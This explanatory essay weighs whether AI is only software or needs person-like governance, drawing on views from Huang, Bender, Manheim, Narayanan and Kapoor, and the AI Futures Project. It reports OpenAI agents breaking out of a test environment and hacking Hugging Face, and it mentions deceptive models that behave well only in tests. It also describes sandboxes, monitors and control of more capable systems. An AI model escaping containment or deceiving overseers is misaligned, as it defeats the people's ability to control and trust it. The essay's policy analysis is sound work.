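# Is AI only code, or does it need controls like those on people? The arguments and the evidence

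## What an AI system is, and what it means to govern one

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the set of laws, standards and working practices that societies use to control how people build and use AI systems. People have long disagreed about what sort of thing these rules govern. Some people hold that AI is software, and that society can handle it like any other product. Others point to systems that now plan, log in to accounts and spend money with little supervision. They want human-style governance, meaning controls modelled on those for people, such as legal duties, identification, licences, supervision and sanctions. Some of the disagreement arises because "AI" covers several different things and people are picturing different ones.

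### Programs, models and agents

A conventional program is a set of rules that a programmer wrote down. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), a study of copyright, patent and liability law, uses tax software as an example. If income passes a threshold, the program applies a higher rate. If the tax comes out wrong, somebody can look for the faulty line and correct it.

Nobody writes such rules for a model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by more than 100 independent experts, explains how developers make one. A model consists of layers of small, connected processing units, and each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. The weights determine the model's output for any input. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with the desired one and adjusts the weights to reduce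 the error, over billions or trillions of examples. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a later stage, developers reward outputs that people prefer or that a checker can confirm as correct, such as a sum or code that runs, and penalise the rest. A model that has processed enough nineteenth-century romantic poetry can produce more of it, though no programmer defined what makes a poem romantic.

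Developers write the training code and choose the examples and rewards, but they do not write the model's behaviour. They also cannot simply inspect the trained model to see how it will behave, because the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. When a model gives a bad answer, there is usually no faulty line of code to fix, so the developer trains it further, changes its instructions or adds a filter.

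A model is still software. The same review describes general-purpose AI systems as software programmes, and conventional code carries out every multiplication that turns an input into an output. Any finished product also has conventional code around the model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other conventionally engineered parts.

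An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a browser, an email account or a means of payment, and a program that lets it take one step after another towards a goal. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, contrasts agents with traditional automation, which follows predefined rules, and with chatbots, which mainly generate responses and leave the user to act on them. Mukherjee and Chang distinguish agents by how predictable their actions are, which is perhaps more useful for lawyers. An image generator will predictably produce a picture, even though nobody can predict exactly which one. With an agent, the course of action is uncertain as well as the result.

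### One task, step by step

The loop at the centre of an agent is quite simple. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes it for Codex, the company's coding agent, and the same loop can book a trip. Suppose a user asks for a train to Edinburgh on Friday after work, a hotel near the station and a train back on Sunday, all for under £300.

A conventional program, called the harness, assembles a text and sends it to the model. The text contains the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools (here a calendar, a browser and a payment service) and the user's request. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool. In this case it returns a request to open Friday's calendar. The harness opens the calendar, finds a meeting that runs until half past five, adds that fact to the text and sends the whole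 text back to the model.

The model next outputs a search for trains after six, and the harness runs it and adds the results to the text. The model then outputs a search for hotels. Every room near the station costs more than the budget allows, so it outputs another search, a mile further out. Eventually it outputs a request to pay, and in a cautious design the harness waits for the user's approval. Once the payment has gone through, the harness adds the confirmation to the text, and the model writes a closing message with the train times and the hotel's address.

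Nobody wrote a rule telling the agent to search a mile further out. A hand-written booking program would have widened its search only if its programmer had foreseen a weekend with no cheap rooms. A chatbot with the same weights but no tools would have written an itinerary and left the user to make the bookings. The tools connected to a model therefore make it an agent, and a company can add them without retraining the model.

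Bolin mentions that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, more than most users are likely to check one by one, so it matters how limits on the model are enforced. Codex runs its own command tool inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer with restricted access to files and the network. It also gives the model a written description of those restrictions and instructions on when to ask the user for permission. Unless the sandbox has a flaw, it enforces its restrictions whatever the model outputs. The written instructions are more like rules for staff, and they work only as far as training has made the model follow instructions reliably. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere are not covered by Codex's sandbox and need their own guardrails.

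### What agents do in late 2026

In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority wrote in *Agentic AI and consumers* that agents had little authority in consumer settings and often handed over to humans. Consumer products have advanced since then. On December 2 OpenAI extended Dots, its always-on personal agents, to Plus subscribers worldwide. Dots had previously been available mainly on the Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. The uses listed in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are mostly domestic. A Dot can spot a rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or notice that a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper and start a refund request once the user approves.

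Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Dots can sign in to websites through a password manager and can make purchases for US subscribers, again with the user's approval. Keverenge adds that they will soon have their own email addresses.

Businesses, especially large ones, also use agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey for the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenues above $1 billion reported scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. About two in ten organisations were scaling up agents that write software.

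### Controls on things and controls on people

Societies already have two sets of controls, one for things and one for people, and road traffic is subject to both. A car must meet safety standards and pass tests before it goes on sale. If the brakes turn out to be faulty, the manufacturer recalls it, and if they fail and injure someone, product liability law lets the victim claim against the manufacturer, often without having to prove carelessness. Drivers learn under supervision, carry a licence that identifies them and that a court can take away, and owe a duty of care to everyone else on the road. If they breach that duty, they may have to pay damages, and in serious cases they go to prison.

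The two families of controls differ in who has to respond. Each control on the car is in practice an instruction to its maker or owner, who must then make the car comply. Controls on the driver depend on the driver understanding the rule and wanting to avoid the penalty.

The law has a matching division between *things* and *persons*. In *Beyond Tools and Persons*, Ning and Ding (2026) describe things as objects that people have rights over, which the law governs through property and product law, and persons as those who hold rights and bear duties. They think that advanced AI systems fit neither category well. They argue that product liability presumes the manufacturer controls what it makes, and that a system that keeps adapting after it is sold weakens that presumption.

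How much it weakens depends largely on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can alter it or switch it off overnight, which is more control than a carmaker has over cars it has already sold. But some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that no one can then recall them. Testing before sale is also limited, because a model's test results do not reliably predict how it will perform in use. These problems with the thing-like controls would remain even if everyone agreed that AI is a product.

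The person-like controls also apply to companies. A company has no body or mind, but the law treats it as a legal person, an entity with rights and duties. It owns property, signs contracts, pays fines and can lose its permission to trade. So an entity can, in principle, have legal duties without being human. Whether AI systems should have any is a separate question, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws declaring that AI is not a legal person. Ning and Ding note that people have used the corporate form to spread accountability so widely that nobody is held accountable, and they cite earlier legal scholars who fear that legal standing for machines would serve the same purpose.

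The comparison between AI agents and companies also has a gap, because humans run companies. Mukherjee and Chang mention this only in a footnote. A fine on a company works because its directors, managers and shareholders would rather not pay it, and an AI agent has no such people inside it. Any argument from companies to AI agents has to identify something else that would make a penalty work, or direct the penalty at people outside the machine.

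### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose the agent pays for a non-refundable room on the wrong weekend. An argument about what to do next can easily shift between four questions.

One is what the agent consists of. The answer is software, meaning code and weights running on chips, and hardly anyone in the debate denies it. (Whether "only code" implies "harmless" is a further step, and a contested one.)

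Another question is how the agent behaves, such as whether it makes this mistake once in ten bookings or once in ten thousand, and whether it ever pays when its instructions say to wait. Only tests and records of real use can answer that. Knowing that the agent is software does not help much, since the tax program is software too.

Those who might be held responsible for the harm include the developer that trained the model, the deployer that built it into a travel service, and the user who was the agent's principal, the person on whose behalf it acted. Lawmakers and courts decide who is responsible. Facts about the machine bear on that decision, but they can make it without a theory of what AI is. According to *Agentic AI and consumers*, UK consumer law applies whether people or AI systems make the decisions, and businesses remain responsible for how they treat their customers either way.

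The last question is whether the agent has interests of its own, so that things can go well or badly for it. Consciousness is relevant to this question. Morris (2026) reports in *VET*, a framework for sorting public claims about AI, that scientists and philosophers generally do not accept that current systems are conscious. Morris also reports that present methods cannot settle whether a machine is conscious.

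Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A dog, for example, has interests but no legal duties, and its owner is responsible if it bites someone. Companies have legal duties even though they feel nothing. The dispute over controls on AI is about what AI systems are made of, how they behave and who is responsible for what they do, and people on every side can leave open whether AI is conscious. Mukherjee and Chang state that AI systems lack human-like consciousness and culpability, but still argue for new liability rules. Ning and Ding would accept limited legal personhood for some future systems, and they regard the debate over machine consciousness as a distraction from governing them.

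Four positions compete over the answers:

- The **only-code view** is that AI, being software or mathematics, is no actor and needs no special control.
- The **ordinary-technology view** is that AI may transform society but remains a tool, which familiar safeguards and institutions can keep under control.
- The **machine-duties view** is that the law should place duties on capable AI agents themselves, much as it does on people.
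- The **human-responsibility view** is that the conduct of AI systems should have legal consequences, but only for the people and companies behind them.

Some of these views are compatible. The ordinary-technology view is mainly about how large the risks are and which institutions can manage them, and the human-responsibility view is about whom the law should hold liable, so one person can hold both. Someone who believes AI is only software can also hold the machine-duties view, because its case rests on what AI agents do.

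## The claim that AI is only code

The best-known statement of the view that AI is only code is *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 2023 essay by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies. Andreessen describes AI as mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He argues that it has no wants of its own because it is not alive and did not go through the evolution that gave animals their drives. On this view, people who fear that AI will decide to kill them misunderstand what kind of thing it is, as they would if they feared the same of a toaster.

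Others draw different conclusions from the same idea. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, uses it to argue against predictions of catastrophe. The academics Emily Bender and Milton Mueller attack the term "artificial intelligence" itself, but neither thinks the technology is harmless.

### Huang's version

Huang called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" in an interview for Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). In September 2026 he told CBS that the world had a 0% chance of ending in 2030, according to *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026).

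He explained his view of AI in a long interview with Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* that same month. According to *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of the conversation, Huang described AI as a heap of code and numbers running on a computer. An agent, in his view, is software that plans and optimises towards an objective somebody has given it. He objected to the word "relentless" for such systems, because persistence implies willpower and AI has only electrical power. He pointed out that operating systems have spawned processes, killed them and put them to sleep for decades, and nobody took the processes for people. He saw no mystery in self-improving AI either, since software has long helped engineers design the computers that run the next generation of software, though he accepted that the cycle is getting faster.

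Klein also asked about an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Huang saw two engineering problems in the incident. One was containment, because the testers had not isolated the agents properly. The other was alignment, by which he meant telling software which ways of reaching its objective are not allowed.

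The controls Jensen Huang accepts are quite demanding. He says a company that cannot make a product safe should not release it, and that it faces civil and possibly criminal liability if it does. He backs safety audits by third parties. If a laboratory cannot contain its experiments at all, he says, "we have to shut the labs down", because the damage to humanity would be too great (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems*, 2026). He also told the Associated Press that AI needs some government regulation and safety standards, and compared it to cars, to which society adapted with sidewalks and crosswalks (Boak, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'*, 2026).

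So Huang accepts some legal control over AI. He says that companies should answer under existing law before legislators write new rules for AI, and he opposes exempting AI companies from laws that already apply to them. Hong (2026) points out in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* that Nvidia sells more chips if AI development continues at full speed, but adds that more security against rogue agents would sell chips too.

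### Two objections to the word "AI"

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth in 1956. Bender (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that the researchers who wrote it needed one label for problems ranging from programming languages to neural networks, and wanted some distance from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. Bender thinks it was a marketing term from the beginning. People now apply it to systems that predict protein shapes, choose chess moves, transcribe speech, match faces and generate text. Bender argues that grouping these separate systems, each built for its own purpose, creates the illusion of one thing that can learn flexibly.

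Bender also criticises the products, including software that purports to predict from a photograph whether someone is a criminal. Bender compares this software to physiognomy, the old pseudoscience of reading character from faces, and links the pursuit of a general learning algorithm to both bad science and harm to society.

"Purpose-built" describes a chess program better than it describes a current language model. The same model can translate a letter, write code and, with tools connected, book a trip, and its developers did not build it for any one of those jobs. But the practical advice is sound. Anyone who proposes to "regulate AI" should name the systems they mean, because a rule for face matching and a rule for coding agents have little in common.

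Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, would drop the label for a different reason. Mueller argues that what people call AI grew out of a worldwide digital ecosystem of computing devices, networks, digitised data and software. Progress in AI depended on improvements in all four, and every problem that people attribute to AI arose earlier, as the internet and other forms of computing developed. On this account, "AI governance" is just digital governance. Mueller wants policymakers to see that governing AI in general would require control over data, chips, the internet, cloud platforms and the distribution of software. Such control would harm free expression, competition and innovation, and Mueller warns that some proposals would centralise power to an extraordinary degree.

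Mueller's history is a good reason to look for existing rules before writing new ones. It is weaker evidence that AI brings no new problem, because a familiar harm can have a new cause. Payment software charged people's cards by mistake long before AI agents existed, but its engineers could usually correct the faulty line of code, which is seldom possible with a trained model.

### Saying that "the AI decided"

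Critics of AI marketing, including Bender, also object to describing machines in human terms, because such language hides the companies responsible. For example, "the AI rejected her loan application" doesn't mention any company. Saying "the bank rejected her application, using a model that it bought from a supplier" would make it clear that she can write to the bank or the supplier.

People easily use this language without meaning to. The Eliza effect, named after a 1960s chatbot, is the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its text is fluent. Huang's complaint about "relentless" is a similar objection, but he worries that such words frighten people, while Bender worries that they let companies avoid responsibility.

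Human words are hard to avoid altogether. Huang's own definition of intelligence, as summarised by 冷眸, is perceiving, reasoning and planning towards a goal, and all of those words come from descriptions of people and animals. They are useful because they are short. A user learns more from "The agent searched a mile further out" than from a list of several billion multiplications. A writer can keep the verb and still name the company, as in "OpenAI's agent broke out of its test environment". The objection to humanlike language is a good rule about wording and blame, but different words do not change what a system does.

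### The argument in steps

The argument against special controls, when someone spells it out, goes roughly like this:

1. AI is computation.
2. Computation has no will.
3. A thing without a will cannot be a threat in itself.
4. So AI needs no special control.

Andreessen accepts nearly all of this argument. Bender and Mueller don't rely on it, since their case is about what the word "AI" refers to and which institutions should deal with the problems. Huang says that AI is computation and has no will, but his readiness to close laboratories is hard to reconcile with the claim that things without a will are no threat.

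### Is a trained model software?

Some people have challenged even the premise that AI is computation. In 2024, the researcher David Manheim argued that AI is not software, because people develop it differently and it behaves and fails differently.

Critics replied that running a model means executing code, down to every multiplication. They argued that ordinary programs also contain large amounts of data, such as the images in a video game. Ordinary programs can be unpredictable too, since the developers of a weather forecasting program cannot say what it will predict for Tuesday. Software also does not need a human author, because programs can write programs. One critic added that people who stop thinking of AI as software tend to drift into philosophy and neglect fixable faults.

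David Manheim, in *Technologies and Terminology*, then withdrew part of the claim. He wrote that the best reply was that an AI system is software in something like the way a human being is chemistry. That is true, but doctors do not think about most patients' problems as chemistry problems. With help from Abram Demski, Manheim compared the arrival of trained models to the arrival of software. An early hardware enthusiast could have insisted that a program is only an arrangement of physical states in a machine. The enthusiast would have been correct, but would not have foreseen that programming would become a profession with its own concepts and skills. Manheim thinks that trained models also need new concepts, and suggests the name "deepware".

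Much of this dispute is about the word "software", because both sides agree on how developers make models. The critics seem to be right about the word, and the premise that AI is computation still holds. Manheim's better point is that people who hear "software" tend to assume that somebody wrote the behaviour and that somebody can look up why it happened. Those assumptions are wrong for a trained model, whatever people call it.

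### What "just biochemistry" proves

The usual reply to "AI is just maths" is that humans are "just biochemistry". *Aren't AIs "just math"?* develops this reply at some length. It is part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The page includes a joke picture that advises anyone attacked by a tiger to remember that the tiger is only a bunch of atoms and biochemical reactions.

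According to the reply, this argument commits the fallacy of composition, which is assuming that a whole must be like its parts. Computers store a photograph of a flower as ones and zeros, but the picture is still of a flower. The brain works with chemicals such as norepinephrine, but people can think about things other than chemistry. Similarly, even though AI is computation, the fact that a multiplication has no will isn't enough to show that AI has none, since people are made of molecules, which have no will either.

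Andreessen also argues that evolution shaped animals to survive and compete, but did not shape AI. The biochemistry reply does not address this argument, which has some force, since there is no obvious reason for a text-producing program to fear death as an animal does. But training also shapes behaviour. Developers reward a model for completing tasks, and a model that finds another route when the first is blocked will complete more of them.

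Whether the result has a "will" depends on what the word means. If a will is a felt desire, the question is about consciousness, which present methods cannot settle. If it only means steering towards a goal and adjusting the plan along the way, then an agent as Huang describes it has one. He also said in the Klein interview that an agent with an incompletely defined objective will naturally look for the most direct path to it. A system without desires can therefore act in ways its makers did not want.

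The reply does not show that AI is dangerous. Daisies and tigers are both biochemistry, and spreadsheets and AI agents are both computation, so telling which of them might hurt someone requires looking at what they do and what they can reach. *Aren't AIs "just math"?* ends by asking why being made of mathematics should stop AIs from doing something more complex tomorrow, when it did not stop them from writing poetry, driving cars or discovering drugs. That is a fair question for anyone who infers a limit on AI from what it is made of. But it gives no evidence that the more complex thing will be harmful, and the book's much larger claim needs other support.

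### Harm without a will

Something without a will can still be a threat, as even old software shows. In 1988 a graduate student released a small self-copying program onto the early internet. It had no will and could not learn, but it spread much faster than the student had intended and slowed thousands of computers until they were unusable. Huang concedes the point when he describes a laboratory whose models "will get out" and damage the world, since by his own account those models would also be code and numbers.

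A defender of the claim could stress the words "in itself", since people wrote and released the worm, and people train and deploy every AI system. This is a reasonable point about blame, and those who want only people and companies to bear legal duties start from it. It helps less with prevention, because the worm stalled computers even though it had no intentions.

The defence is partly right, however, because a model whose output reaches nobody and nothing can do no damage. It can affect the world once people read its output or connect it to bank accounts, servers or robot bodies, and people choose those connections. That is why Huang's emphasis on containment makes sense, and why two agents built on identical weights can pose very different risks.

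The conclusion would not follow even if all the premises were true. Societies have special controls on medicines, aircraft and explosives, though no one thinks that any of these has a will. The controls exist because of what the products can do and how hard it is for a buyer to check them. Equally, a dangerous product may need no new rules if existing ones deal with it adequately. Huang believes roughly this about AI, and much of the ordinary-technology view depends on it.

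Calling AI "only code" does not answer the main question, which is whether the methods used to control ordinary software also work on trained models. One of those methods is reading the code.

### Reading a model

In one sense a model is completely open to inspection, because anyone who has the weights can print every number. Jensen Huang told a Senate committee in December 2026 that open models help researchers examine AI and improve its safety (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026), and outside research certainly requires this access. But while a programmer can read a line in a tax program and say what it is for, nobody can do this for a number picked from a model, because a single number usually has no function that a person could name.

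Large conventional programs are hard to follow too, and no one person understands all of a modern operating system. Manheim grants that any system is inscrutable until someone understands it. But he argues that every large software project has people who understand at least large sections of it, because they could not have built it otherwise. Developers can build a deep learning model without that understanding. Manheim expects these models to remain too complex for people to understand fully, even if research on explaining them goes well.

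*Aren't AIs "just math"?* is more hopeful on this point, perhaps surprisingly, given how pessimistic it is about everything else. It says that there is nothing magical about how complicated behaviour comes from simple parts, and that people may well be able to learn how a model works, although they do not know yet.

The field that looks for it is called interpretability, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a team in that field. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a neural network had turned out to be difficult, and that the team would now concentrate on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. One approach, translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text, is going well. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable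 enough to be the main defence.

People can now translate parts of what happens inside a model into terms they can read, but the translation contains errors and gives much less assurance than a code review. An engineer who reviews a payment program can check that no path through the code leads to a payment without approval. Current interpretability tools might detect internal activity that looks like preparation for an unapproved payment, but they cannot establish that the model will never make one.

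Huang told Klein that his company, Nvidia, puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most AI laboratories put about 80% into making models more capable. He expects the laboratories' balance to reverse, and according to Dina he said that the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold. More testing would surely help, but verifying a chip means checking it against a specification that engineers wrote, down to the result that each circuit should produce. No such specification exists for a general-purpose model, which has to handle requests that nobody has thought of yet. Its developers can test it on a very large sample of tasks, but they still have to guess how it will behave on the rest.

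Engineers can partly overcome this by controlling a model from the outside. In September 2026, Nvidia released a system for this, the Open Agent Safety Platform, which Hong describes. One component, OpenShell, is a sandbox like the one in Codex, and it also restricts an agent's access to tools and passwords. Another, Sentry, runs on separate processors and monitors what the agent does. Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to cross its boundary.

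None of this requires anyone to understand the weights, which is a point in favour of treating AI safety as engineering. But somebody does have to decide beforehand what the agent may do. A file permission or a limit such as "spend no more than £300" is easy to write down. "Book something she would be happy with" is harder, and an agent can get it wrong without crossing any boundary that Sentry could monitor.

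## The case for ordinary safeguards

Spending limits and restricted file access were routine long before AI agents existed. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safeguards like these, backed by existing institutions, can keep even much more advanced AI under control. *AI as Normal Technology*, the essay in which they make this argument, is probably the best-known statement of the ordinary-technology view. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025.

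Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They use the phrase "AI as normal technology" to describe AI today, to predict its foreseeable future and to prescribe how people should treat it, as a tool that they can and should keep control of. They are arguing against people who treat AI as something like a separate species, on its way to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) conceded that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they had doubted that it would make this disagreement clear.

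A reader can accept the paper's description and still doubt its prediction. The paper also limits its prediction, leaving out military AI and whatever comes after the world it describes, in which AI is far more advanced than today's. It suggests that predicting that later period would be like foreseeing computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

### Why the effects may come slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress in AI into stages that move at different speeds. A laboratory invents a method, such as a better way of training models. Companies turn it into applications, people and firms adopt them, and eventually workplaces and laws change to get the most out of them. After a better model for reading medical notes came out, a company would still have to build a product around it, doctors would have to learn when to trust it, and the hospital might have to reorganise its record-keeping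 before anyone saved time.

Where mistakes can do serious harm, the need for safety slows adoption further. Epic, a supplier of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so the test data partly contained the answer. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not let them learn by crashing.

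Institutions also take time to adapt. Electric dynamos barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first generating station. The gains came once owners had redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too. They note that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

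In this view, AI's benefits and risks both arise when people deploy it. A slow rollout therefore gives companies, regulators and users many chances to catch problems, even if a laboratory suddenly develops much better methods.

### Safeguards around the model

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that discussions of AI control concentrate on two extremes: aligning a model and then leaving safety decisions to it, or having a person approve every action. The second either removes most of the benefit of automation or turns into rubber-stamping. They prefer the many options in between. Auditors can test a system before and during use, and monitors can alert a person only when something looks wrong. Circuit breakers can halt a system at a set threshold, as they do in stock markets, where regulators tightened the rules after the "Flash Crash" of 2010. Designers can also make actions reversible. If an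 AI travel agent's payment tool accepts only refundable rooms, regardless of what the model outputs, booking the wrong weekend costs very little.

Their objection to treating a model as humanlike is practical, and they illustrate it with phishing, in which an attacker emails an employee to trick them into giving away a password. The attacker can use a model for separate tasks, such as searching social media for personal details, choosing targets and writing a friendly message. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and only the attacker's own program connects them, so a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish phishing from marketing.

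Giving a model the user's personal information or search history so that it can judge the user's intentions breaks the principle of least privilege. Under this basic rule of computer security, each person or program gets only the access its task requires. People who think of the model as a kind of assistant may want to give it this data because a human assistant might become suspicious and ask questions. But anyone who tricks or breaks into the system can then steal the data.

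Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where the attack arrives. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training were developed to stop human attackers, and they work regardless of who or what wrote the message.

This is a good argument against relying on a model to police its users. It is less useful for agents, because people give them broad access for convenience. A Dot, one of OpenAI's personal agents, has to see someone's internet bill to notice that it has gone up. Least privilege still applies, but limiting an agent's access can make the product less attractive. And once an agent has permission to pay for things, its user also needs it to choose well. Narayanan and Kapoor credit alignment with reducing harmful outputs, but they do not want safety to depend on it.

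Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous misunderstandings to show up early. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. A model that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards is a harder case. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but call it an engineering problem that developers can work on during development and after release.

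All this assumes that companies will install the safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor think that market forces will often be enough and that regulation should fill the gaps. Among developers of driverless cars, Waymo had a strong safety culture and pulled ahead of Cruise, which lost its licence. They admit that social media went differently. When a car hits someone, people can usually trace the harm to the product, but researchers still argue about what recommendation algorithms have done to society, and regulators were slow to act. Some uses of AI will resemble cars in this respect and others will resemble social media. They concede a lot here, because market pressure works poorly when nobody can show who caused the harm.

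### Models as markets and bureaucracies

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi also reject the view of large models as future agents with motives of their own, but they compare the models to institutions. They call that view a category error in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), which builds on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* by Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025). The earlier paper described such models as a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated.

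The comparison rests on coarse-graining, which means reducing something complex to a summary people can use. A price condenses a great deal of information about production into one number. A census sorts millions of people into a few categories. A language model condenses an enormous amount of text into statistical patterns that people can query in ordinary language. Every such summary leaves something out, and the omissions help some people and hurt others.

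Their example is the grain market of nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect each load. The owners of the grain elevators learned to mix in just enough good grain to lift a poor batch into a higher grade, and kept the difference in price. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble fighting a system that looked merely technical.

Farrell and Shalizi apply this to proposals to replace officials with AI. Officials do more than pass orders down, which supporters of the idea imagine AI would do without distortion. Much of their work is weighing goals that have no common measure, as the US War Production Board did when it balanced military needs against civilian ones, and no optimisation method can determine the right balance. Subordinates would also keep manipulating the information their superiors use. Chinese provincial officials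 have manipulated statistics because their superiors judged them by figures such as economic growth. If the superiors relied on reports written by a language model, the juniors could shape the documents that the model draws on.

The comparison with markets and bureaucracies is useful for AI in welfare offices or banks, where the important questions are what the system ignores and who can challenge the result. It fits agents less well, because developers have also trained them to complete tasks, and "summary of a body of text" describes such systems poorly. The comparison also does not obviously favour light controls, since societies have made special rules for markets and bureaucracies, such as competition law and rights of appeal.

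### The dispute over the speed of adoption

The most direct critique of *AI as Normal Technology* is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which the AI Futures Project published in mid-2025. The project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent.

The project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals and courts, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital has to approve a sepsis tool, pay for it and train people to use it, but a doctor needs only a phone to use a chatbot. The project cites a study from about a year earlier in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in one year, and 62% of programmers in a Stack Overflow survey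 used it to help write code. Millions of people went on asking the chatbot Grok factual questions even after an update that summer led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and its company briefly took it offline.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 that "deployment is not diffusion", because people can have access to a tool without using it much or for anything important. ChatGPT had offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, for almost a year, but fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

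The two figures for doctors, 76% and 12%, cannot measure the same thing. "Clinical decisions" may cover anything from checking a dose to choosing a treatment, and neither figure shows how often the AI changed what the doctor did.

Later figures have not settled the argument. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and that 88% of organisations had adopted AI. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that electricity took around four decades to reach 70% of US households and the telephone about six, though diffusion times have generally been falling. People have taken up AI unusually fast, but how deeply they use it is less clear. The share of smaller organisations scaling up agents did not grow in the year before McKinsey's 2026 survey.

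According to a commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan once said that a fairly general-purpose personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would change the assessment. Judging by their features, OpenAI's Dots look like such an assistant, but whether they meet the test depends on how reliably they work.

Average adoption rates across the population may matter less than either side's statistics suggest, because the AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with adoption by AI laboratories, the government and the military. Laboratories face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. If AI research speeds up inside a few companies, slow adoption by hospitals will not hold it back. Narayanan and Kapoor's historical evidence is strong for the economy as a whole but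 much weaker for these companies, and they chose not to cover military AI.

A doctor who uses an AI tool on their phone bypasses the hospital's purchasing checks, because the hospital never bought the tool. The safeguards that apply to the doctor personally remain. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, the doctor can still lose their licence or face a malpractice claim.

### Controlling something more capable

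The AI Futures Project agrees that audits, monitors and access limits are valuable while AI is near human level, because they give people time to find something better. It doubts that they would work against much more capable systems. It cites an old computer-security joke that divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password will stop ordinary criminals but not Mossad. Intelligence agencies know this about each other, so they secure their computers but also try to make sure that their own staff aren't working for the enemy. In this analogy, alignment is the equivalent of checking that staff are loyal.

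Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Their confidence comes from the view that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that humans have gained it through tools rather than better brains. They see AI as one more tool, so they think the fair comparison is between AI alone and people using AI. They expect AI alone to far outperform those people in only a few areas, such as chess, where speed of calculation decides the result. In the 2025 essay they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

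The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit on performance to lie at the human level. The political scientist Philip Tetlock began formal studies of forecasting around 1985 and eventually identified a small group of "superforecasters" who beat the previous best, and later tools improved on their results. At each stage, an observer could have mistaken the current record for the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never treated human performance as fixed, and that better tools, including AI, keep raising it.

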